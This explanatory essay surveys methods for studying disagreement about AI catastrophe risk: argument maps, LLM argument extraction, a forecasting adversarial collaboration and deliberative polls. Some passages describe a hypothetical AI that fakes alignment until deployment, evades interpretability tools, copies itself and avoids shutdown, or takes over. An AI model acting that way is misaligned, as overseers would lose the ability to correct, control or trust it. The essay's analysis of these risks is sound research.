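The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to turn this diagram into a working model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded it for a year, and volunteers kept it going afterwards. The team published a preliminary version in 2021 as a series of eight posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, followed by a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The model has six main parts:

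- analogies and general assumptions about intelligence
- the routes by which people might build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do almost all economically relevant information work
- how fast capabilities would then grow
- whether training could produce systems with unintended goals
- what different programmes of safety research might achieve
- the ways in which things could end in catastrophe

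The team finished a qualitative map of most of this and a first version of the software, which can accept probabilities. Some parts remained incomplete, including the module on whether advanced AI will be a goal-maximising agent, a question that Cottier and Shah had called a strong crux.

The team also planned to ask outside experts for the probabilities, but it does not seem to have done so. In the last of the eight posts, it said it had tried its methods only on its own members. It first wanted to find out whether experts understood the terms in the same way, since a forecast of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive means little if each respondent understands it differently. To do this, it had adapted a technique from anthropology in which an expert sorts cards bearing terms such as "AI safety" into groups, adds any that are missing and explains the grouping aloud. It admitted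 that it hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. MTAIR therefore shows what some well-read researchers thought the disagreements were, but gives little information about how strongly experts hold each view.

### One branch, claim by claim

MTAIR's branch on learned optimisation covers how an AI could acquire goals that its developers never chose. Training is a search for a program that scores well. The program it finds may itself search for ways to reach some goal, in which case researchers call it a mesa-optimiser. Suppose developers want a program that finds the exit of any maze, but all the doors in the training mazes, including the exits, are red. They might get a program that is very good at finding red doors. It would do well in training but later walk past a green exit.

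On the map, this leads to a dangerous failure only if four claims are all true:

1. The advanced AI contains a mesa-optimiser.
2. The mesa-optimiser behaves as intended in training, but its goal comes apart from the developers' goal elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is bad enough that people can't safely correct the system.
4. The developers fail to stop its deployment.

The first claim depends partly on how people build the AI. Someone who expects it to come from copying a human brain into software has a reason to reject the claim, because no training process would be searching for programs. People who expect machine learning disagree about whether a program that searches for solutions copes better with new situations than a bundle of specialised routines, and whether developers will train on broad tasks that favour such a program. Predicting the next word in a huge collection of text is a broad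 task. The team also used analogies, including natural selection, which optimised for reproduction but produced humans who want other things. It cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so anyone using the map today would need to update the evidence here.

According to the team, the second claim attracted little debate because there are many more ways to do well in training than to share the developers' goal.

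People disagree much more about the third. Paul Christiano has argued that an AI which is sufficiently willing to accept correction will tend to become more so, so small errors would correct themselves. The unintended goals might also be odd but harmless. The most worrying possibility is deception, where a system that understands what its developers want but has different goals behaves well until training is over. The team compared it to someone on a trial period who works hard only until he gets the permanent job. One reason to expect deception is that almost any goal gives a system a motive for it, whereas sincere willingness to accept correction requires a rather specific goal. But deception benefits the system only if it cares about what happens after the current round of training, and some researchers hope to build systems that don't.

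The fourth claim is true unless the developers both notice the danger and coordinate to stop. Interpretability tools could help them notice it, although the team allowed that a deceptive system might exploit weaknesses in the tools and leave its developers worse off than before. Respondents to CaML's poll disagreed about whether deceptive AIs can hide from such tools, and the map shows what depends on the answer. In this branch, the answer makes little difference to anyone who rejects one of the first three claims.

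An expert who gives a low figure for "its goals conflict with what people want", as expert B does with 0.1, could doubt any one of these steps. A conversation about Christiano's argument would be quite different from one about interpretability.

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, the seventh MTAIR post, traces how failures of alignment could lead to catastrophe. If people haven't aligned the system in advance and can't correct it as they go, the result is a misaligned AI. Catastrophe can then happen in two ways. A single project or coalition might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition, or people might gradually lose control to many AI systems, none of which ever dominates.

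### Maps extracted by language models

MTAIR's volunteers had to read a lot to draw their map, and it was out of date within a few years. Language models can read much faster. For their podcast study, Koçak and colleagues used them to summarise what each guest on 491 episodes said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then independently split the summaries into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their answers and made the final choice. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in unstated premises, which 76% of the 1,943 conclusions needed.

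In the first version of their study, from 2025, Koçak and colleagues concluded that the dispute over existential risk arises "fundamentally from differences in causal premises about design vs. emergence". Optimists see AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists see a process whose results nobody fully foresees. The September 2026 version keeps this contrast but gives forecasts a larger role. Causal claims were the most common root of disagreement, but they divided people only about 1.4 times as often as expected from how much people talked about them, compared with 2.4 times for forecasts. Current facts divided people only half as often as expected.

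The contrast between design and emergence is also the researchers' own interpretation, since the models listed the causal arguments on each side and the researchers then matched the two lists by hand. On the pessimistic side, the most common claim was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans (14 arguments from 12 speakers). On the optimistic side, the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it appeared in only six arguments, while the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term appeared in ten. Someone who holds the latter view, which is about timing, could still agree with the pessimists about emergence.

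To check the extraction, two doctoral students broke down 30 of the summaries by hand and then reviewed the models' output for them. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments and said the models had missed some arguments. After the team revised the system, the students reviewed its June 2026 output for the same summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented.

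This is good evidence that the models represent a summary fairly, but weaker evidence for the final percentages. The students started from summaries that the models had written, not from the transcripts, and did not check the later steps in which the models decided which premises conflict and which conflicts are roots. The same 30 summaries also yielded 109 arguments in one version and 200 in the other, so the count evidently depends a good deal on who or what does the counting.

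*AMTAIR* also extracts probabilities. The software prompts a language model to identify which claims influence which, then to estimate how likely each claim is, given the claims that influence it. It turned Carlsmith's argument into a network of 23 nodes and 29 links in minutes, a job that its developer thinks might take an expert days.

As the main check, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer separately mapped a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about the existential risks of near-term AI, which took them four to six hours each. They agreed almost perfectly on the core structure, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. On reading that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare, one person might reasonably write 0.4 and another 0.7. Over a chain of three such premises, the first would get 0.064 and the second 0.343, a fivefold difference that is not much smaller than the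 gap between experts A and B.

The comparison is better evidence of how much human readers differ than of how well the software works. *AMTAIR* reports that the software's probabilities fell within the range of human interpretations, but that range is so wide that the test is easy to pass. The account gives no accuracy score and leaves full validation to future work. Even its textbook example contains a mistake. The table of results lists the overall probability of the sprinkler running as 0.448 and of wet grass as 0.322, but the seven starting numbers imply 0.322 for the sprinkler and 0.453 for the grass, so the two seem to have been swapped. The software checks that each pair of probabilities adds up to one, which would not catch this error. A reader can find it with a calculator in a network of three nodes, but a similar error in a network of 23 nodes would probably go unnoticed.

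### Long chains and connected premises

Critics of premise-by-premise estimates often point out that long chains almost automatically produce low numbers. Ten premises at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35. If someone thinks a claim is 50% likely and a mapmaker splits it into five steps, they must give each step about 0.87 to stay consistent. Few people have intuitions that precise, and someone who answers 0.8 each time, which sounds confident, ends up at 0.33. A single chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and other routes add to the risk.

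This is a good reason not to take a product of probabilities at face value, but it doesn't always favour optimists. To stop a deployment on MTAIR's map, developers have to both notice a danger and coordinate. If each has a probability of 0.7, they would fail about half the time, and splitting "coordinate" into further steps would make safety look even less likely. Organisers can also ask for the overall probability and have the expert reconcile it with the product. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader asked whether estimates built from detailed questions are more accurate than asking experts directly about the total risk. The reply was that this depends on how well experts answer each kind of question, which nobody seems to know yet for AI catastrophe.

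On the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. If each premise had a probability of 0.9, this difference would lower the probability of the pessimistic conclusion by only about two percentage points, so argument length can't explain much of the disagreement there. The calculated gap between A and B is also less exposed to this problem than the totals are, because both answer the same three questions.

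The premises also may not be independent. In MTAIR's model, for example, fast progress makes it harder to correct a misaligned AI and easier for one project to pull ahead of everyone else. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of these two problems has a probability of 0.8 if it is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Each then has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25. But the probability that both occur is 0.34, because they tend to occur together.

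Multiplication gives the right answer if each probability is conditional on the premises before it, as in the example of A and B, so the mistake lies in how people answer the questions. A Bayesian network can deal with it explicitly by adding a node for the speed of progress, but this means asking experts more questions. A node with three yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and a network the size of *AMTAIR*'s version of Carlsmith's argument needs at least 59. Experts are unlikely to think carefully about each of them, and the software fills the gaps with neutral defaults that perhaps nobody believes.

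### Who draws the boxes

The choice of boxes in a map can favour one side before anyone enters a number. MTAIR's branch on learned optimisation draws mostly on a single line of work that takes the danger seriously. The team read responses and alternative views but did not include them explicitly. The team also acknowledged that its model of catastrophe leaves out worlds in which some advanced AIs are aligned and others are not. The map therefore has no place for LeCun's claim that good AIs could be used against rogue ones, which is one of the three root disagreements in his dispute with Yampolskiy.

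People found other gaps when they tried to use the maps. One reader of Cottier and Shah's diagram pointed out that it leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, along with non-technical questions such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Another asked about one of the arrows and was told that, a few months on, the original reason for it was no longer certain. A different arrow had been left out because the connection seemed too weak to justify the clutter. MTAIR's later quantitative model, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, treats a trillion dollars' worth of damage as a stage on the way to an AI takeover. A comment on that paper describes a workshop where participants found that this stage fitted some scenarios badly, including a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure.

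These examples can also be read as a defence of maps. The readers could object to a particular arrow or stage because it was on the page, whereas they might have missed the same assumption in an essay. MTAIR's card-sorting exercise was meant to let experts supply their own categories before seeing the team's. As a stronger safeguard, each side could draw its own map and see whether the other can fill it in. If the other side can't, the two disagree about which questions to ask, and calculations like the one for A and B can't be done until they agree on the questions.

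Some people object to the whole exercise rather than to a particular premise, because they give little weight to any theoretical argument with several steps. Sceptics in one adversarial collaboration took this view. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about existential risk from AI are speculation, not science, because they offer no testable hypothesis. A sceptic might accept all three of expert A's figures if pressed, but think that arguments of this kind are reliable only one time in ten and otherwise fall back on a probability of 0.001. The sceptic's estimate would then be 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.028, which is lower than B's even though the sceptic disputes none of A's figures.

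MTAIR added such doubts to its model as "meta-uncertainties", including the reliability of long-term forecasting and the chance that the map's own structure is wrong. The map then at least shows where A and the sceptic actually disagree. They could stop arguing about AI for a while and check how well similar arguments have done in the past, although they might disagree about which ones are similar.

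Even a good map does not show how many people hold each view. An argument that one person believes gets the same kind of box as the consensus of a field. Koçak and colleagues report how many speakers made each argument, but the speakers were podcast guests. AI Impacts, a research group, set out ten arguments for existential risk premise by premise and invited readers to vote on how compelling each argument was. Because people voted on whole arguments, even a clear result would not show which premise they rejected. One voter who worried about AI said that none of the ten explained why well. The votes also can't simply be added up, because AI Impacts noted that several of the arguments describe the same scenario in different terms.

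MTAIR's later model represents the spread of expert opinion as a distribution separate from each expert's uncertainty about what will happen. Someone still has to fill in that distribution by asking a reasonably representative group of experts about each premise, as the original project planned.

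## Adversarial collaboration: looking for questions that would change minds

Two researchers may discover, perhaps with an argument map, that they disagree about whether training gives AI systems dangerous goals, but still not know what evidence would change either's mind. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work this out together. Each first describes the other's view fairly, often with a neutral moderator present, and then both agree in advance which results would change their minds.

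### Agreeing on a test in advance

In an ordinary academic dispute, each side runs its own studies and can blame the other side's methods for any result it dislikes. Opponents who design a study together give up that excuse, because both approved the method before seeing the results. They also have to state exactly what their theories predict, and some discover that they were using the same word for different things.

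Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Participants rarely abandoned their theories, but many came to understand better when each side's theory holds. One scholar reported that a choice their own team had made in its analysis partly caused the conflict with the rival model.

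Most of the scholars surveyed thought the work was very good and would do it again. The results probably make the method look better than it is, though, because everyone who responded came from a project that had finished or nearly finished.

No experiment can show whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, but people who disagree about the risk can look for cruxes that will resolve much sooner.

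### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published their article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in 2025.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a year earlier. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff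 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

The sceptics worked on the project for a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants for 31. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that each participant considered for about ten minutes, and four that they considered for about an hour. All but one of the questions would resolve by 2030.

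For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated what their forecast must be if it didn't.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. (Lohn's example used the starting figures.) Even this modest convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the attention that politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

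### How much a question would tell one person

To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called value of information. Call the existential catastrophe U and the possible crux C. In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts U at 25% and C at 20%. If C happens, the participant's forecast of U will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these two figures have to average out at the current forecast:

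0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

This is the law of total probability. Someone who expected their forecast to rise on average should have raised it already. The average change is therefore always zero, so value of information measures the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) means the probability of U if C happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

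D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0536 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Learning for certain whether U will happen would have a VOI of 0.244 for this participant, so the crux has about 5% of the value of knowing the answer.

D is more useful as a percentage of the oracle's value than as a raw number. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, but D is still almost nine times as large for the second change. As a percentage of the oracle's value, the first change scores higher, at about 5% compared with 0.8%.

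For the median concerned participant, the most informative question was worth 5.3% of the oracle, and for the median sceptic 9.5%. Many popular topics were worth nothing. Six questions had no value for the median participant in either group, including whether the American economy will grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government will require AI systems to be tested before release. In the data that the Forecasting Research Institute published as *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic called Eve puts U at 3% and would keep it there whether or not AI plays a large part in the worst cyberattacks.

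Concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment research and whether major powers go to war. Sceptics cared more about whether technology capable of killing everyone is coming and whether an AI manipulates an election. For both groups, the most informative question to be resolved by 2030 was whether people they already trust will have changed their minds. If experts chosen by the concerned side agreed by 2030 that alignment had a solution in principle, the median concerned forecast would drop to 2%, while the median sceptic's forecast would not change.

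### Why a shared crux needs disagreement about its chance

A question can be informative for both sides and still not bring them together. The report also describes a sceptic who puts U at 1% and has a crux with a 20% chance. This sceptic would go to 3.37% if the crux happened and 0.41% if it didn't. Suppose the sceptic and the concerned participant from the earlier example had the same event in mind:

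| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| If C happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.83 |
| If C doesn't happen (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.29 |
| Weighted average | 25% | 1% | 24 |

If C happens, the two will almost agree. But C probably won't happen, in which case they will be further apart than before. The expected gap is exactly what it is now.

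A crux can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts only if they disagree about how likely it is. Each person's two possible forecasts average out to their current one, so if both give the event the same chance, the difference between them also averages out to the current difference. If one outcome would reverse which forecast is higher, the expected distance between them grows.

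The direction of that disagreement matters as well. Let the more worried person give C the chance p and the less worried person the chance q, and let w be the chance used for the average. If their forecasts don't swap places, the gap narrows in expectation by

(p − w) × (worried person's forecast if C happens − their forecast if it doesn't) + (w − q) × (the same difference for the other person)

Since w lies between p and q, the result is positive if the worried person thinks an alarming event more likely than the other person does, or a reassuring event less likely. If these comparisons are reversed, the two people should expect to drift apart.

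The study's second measure, value of discrimination, works in the same way on a logarithmic scale. It defines disagreement between forecasts a and b as J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a), and subtracts the expected disagreement from the current one:

VOD = J(now) − [w × J(if C happens) + (1 − w) × J(if C doesn't)]

To get w, the organisers convert the two people's chances for C into odds, take the geometric mean and convert the result back to a chance. If both give the same chance, w is that chance. The rule about equal chances holds here too, because J is convex, so the disagreement between two averages is never larger than the average disagreement. In the table above, J would rise from 0.36 to an expected 0.47, so the VOD is negative even though the crux is among the more informative ones for both people.

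*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to list the sub-questions a forecast depends on and treat as cruxes those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. By this calculation, a question can bring people together only if they disagree on it, but some of the questions they disagree on would drive them apart.

### The best shared crux

The question that did best on this measure was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant put the probability of such a conclusion at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%. This question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant,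 counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of the crux | Forecast now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

They report that the gap would narrow from 22.7 points to an expected 21.48, or by 5.35%. That percentage is correct on the logarithmic scale, but they applied it to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the gaps directly, with w at 22.2%, gives an expected gap of about 21.67 points, so the best shared crux would narrow the gap by roughly one point.

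Even that point depends on whose probability one uses. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is about 20.9 points, because Yael will probably have to lower her forecast. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Blake's forecast hardly moves either way, so Yael has no reason to expect the question to bring them closer. Both forecasts would also move in the same direction rather than toward each other, and if METR does find these abilities, the gap will widen to about 30 points.

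Participants disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Ume, who was among the concerned, would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a misaligned system clever enough to do these things would not reveal them in a test. Gus, a sceptic, would raise his from 0.5% to 5%. Another sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities. The wording allows this, because "avoiding shutdown" could mean renting servers from several companies or breaking into a guarded data centre.

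The question most likely to widen disagreement was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will have halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave this a 20% chance and would lower that estimate to 15% if it happened. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave it a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate if it happened. Because Riley is more worried than Claire but thinks this reassuring event is more likely, the expected gap between their estimates grows from about 30 points to about 33.

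Participants also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI is close. Arguing about whether the growth will happen would not settle much, because participants disagree about how it would affect the risk.

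### A crux that has probably resolved

One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the mathematician David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved with AI in November 2026. Under the study's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether AI found the key pieces, but the answer is very likely yes.

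The sceptics did better on this question, with a median forecast of 20% compared with 10% for the concerned group. But one question is weak evidence about which group forecasts AI better, and both groups thought the event unlikely.

Judging by their own forecasts, the participants should hardly react. The median concerned forecast of catastrophe was 20% if this happened and 23.75% if it didn't, and the sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Their actual reactions may differ from these predictions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several of them then lowered their forecasts during the study because of how policymakers were responding.

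The other 2030 questions can be answered yes early, but they can't be answered no until the deadline. This matters for the METR question, because only a no would narrow the gap.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the groups might still disagree. The first was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other or didn't understand each other's arguments. At the end of the study, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew, for instance, that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and distrust theories without real-world examples. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the first explanation in one place and "strong" evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing,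 and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them.

The second explanation was that the groups expect different things to happen by 2030. They do, but no single question accounted for much of the gap.

The third was that they expect different things in the longer run, and here the numbers came much closer together. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale in the median country. These are the median answers for when one of them would first occur:

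| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.) Both groups thought that AI will probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks will still need people, that robots will lag behind software, and that society may decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

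The 40% and 30% estimates are close, but the two groups may fear different outcomes, since the survey didn't ask which ones they had in mind for later centuries. Before 2100, the concerned group worried mainly about extinction, with a median of 12% for AI causing it intentionally. The sceptics put that at 0.02%, and nearly all of their 7.6% estimate for that period seems to come from low well-being, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI doing harm that nobody intended.

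The fourth explanation was that the groups see the world differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics saw the claim that AI will kill everyone as extraordinary, while concerned participants saw the claim that humans will survive alongside something much smarter than themselves that way.

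One concerned participant noticed that both sides multiply a long chain of probabilities, as in the argument maps above, but build different chains. Sceptics list everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out and get a low risk, while concerned participants list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive and get a high one. This is probably the most useful of the four explanations, although it rests on the organisers' reading of the discussions rather than on a test. It would also explain why the search for cruxes achieved so little, since people can't learn from news about AI which kind of chain to trust.

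### How far the results reach

The organisers chose the two sides for being far apart, so the gap between them doesn't estimate how much experts in general disagree. The choice also limited how much the sceptics could be expected to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%, because their current forecast would then have to be higher than 0.1%. People in the middle might have learned more from each other. Since most sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned participants were AI specialists, the study can't separate differences in worldview from differences in training or profession.

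Eleven people per group is also very few for ranking 37 questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants to see how much the rankings depended on chance, only a few of the top questions kept their places reliably, and most of the sceptics' ranking looked like noise. Individual answers were unstable too. One question asked about two AI disasters in a row, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37% when given ten minutes to think, and at 17% in the version that allowed an hour.

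The definition of existential catastrophe was very narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a few hundred million people alive would not count. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% partly because the discussions made such a takeover seem more plausible, so part of that drop reflected a shift to a different bad outcome rather than reduced concern. But a broader definition would not have removed the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

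Opponents who must agree on a test may also settle for one that matters little to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that researchers who look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can end up testing peripheral claims. The METR question has some of this weakness. Many sceptics doubted above all that an AI could kill everyone, and a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is still a long way from being able to do that.

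The finding that near-term events explain little of the disagreement applies only to one question at a time. No participant forecast what they would think if several events happened together. By the end of 2030, the participants will know the answers to almost all the questions, and a sceptic who would barely change their mind after any one surprise might change it more after five.

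## Deliberative polls: measuring views before and after discussion

A deliberative poll starts with a random sample of a population, which an organiser needs to find out what the whole population would think after discussion. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk couldn't show what experts in general would think after weeks of argument, because its participants came from opposite ends of the debate.

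### Why a first answer may not be enough

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first deliberative poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). He argues that ordinary polls may record only first impressions, because one person's opinion has almost no effect on policy and most people therefore have little reason to study an issue. The economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance". The people who have studied an issue closely are often activists with untypical views.

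A deliberative poll estimates what people would think if they had balanced information and a chance to discuss it, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and his colleagues argue that the poll's random sample represents everyone and that the event gives participants a reason to think.

No later election or survey can check that estimate, because most of the public never deliberates. The political theorist Cristina Lafont has also asked why people who didn't take part should feel represented by participants who changed their minds during the discussion. This objection is serious if a government treats the result as a mandate, but less so if it only wants advice, as it usually would from experts.

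### From the first survey to the second

In 2021, Fishkin's group ran a deliberative poll on climate and energy. A survey organisation drew a representative sample of 962 Americans to take part and a separate control group of 661. Both groups answered 72 policy questions in August. The participants then received briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal and met by video in 104 small groups.

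Software moderated the discussions. It gave each speaker up to 45 seconds, kept a queue, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened when people were uncivil. Each group voted on when to move to the next proposal and chose two questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. Everyone, including the control group, answered the survey again in late September.

Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Most Republicans came to support "serious action to reduce greenhouse gases", while Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear plants.

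The control group shows how much opinion would have moved without the event. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 44% in the control group. The event then accounts for about 11 of the 15 points, and the other four come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

### Recent polls about AI

Fishkin's group has run several deliberative polls on AI, all with members of the public as participants and experts only as witnesses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulated algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

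The lab's summary describes this design but does not report whether opinions shifted, and only large shifts would have been detectable in the Colorado group. If half of each group supported a proposal at the end, the difference between the Colorado participants and their controls would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 9 for the national groups. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that Colorado has since changed the law, so some of the answers may be out of date.

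In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents (systems that plan and act on a user's behalf) in a forum with six company partners, including Meta and Microsoft. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material for balance. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent needed a person's approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that ask about a user's culture to ones that guess it from location or language. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures, so readers can't tell which of these views participants already held before the discussion.

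Full figures are available for a related poll that month, in which 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported these shifts, among others:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after | Don't know before | Don't know after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user controls what the glasses process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
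| The glasses always process their surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |

(The remaining participants were in the middle.)

Some of these shifts come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves rose by 18 points while support fell by only about two, so most of the new opposition must have come from people who had been in the middle or had answered "don't know". Support for government control rose by seven points while "don't know" answers fell by seven, and the average rating hardly moved.

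Participants also learned more about terms than about how AI works. The share who could pick out an accurate description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. This may not matter much for deciding who should control a pair of glasses, which is largely a question of values, but it would matter a great deal if they were judging whether a deceptive AI could hide its goals from interpretability tools.

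The lab surveyed a control group twice, but its report compares the control group with the participants only before the event. The shifts in the table may therefore include changes that would have happened without any discussion. In all ten national samples from the lab's AI forums since 2023, the share of people who said that AI had a positive effect on their lives rose by 1 to 12 points after deliberation. These increases may also include changes that would have happened anyway. Participants may have learned about useful applications, or a long event about a company's products may simply have made them feel friendlier towards those products.

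### Does it take other people?

A deliberative poll combines reading, discussion, expert answers and several hours of attention, and any of these could change people's minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested a version in which people talked with a language model instead of each other. The study used 65 proposals from four earlier American deliberative polls, on subjects from tax reform to chatbots, and recruited 4,088 participants. Each participant gave their views on one group of proposals before and after talking with one of six language models. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest, as a control group, talked about travel.

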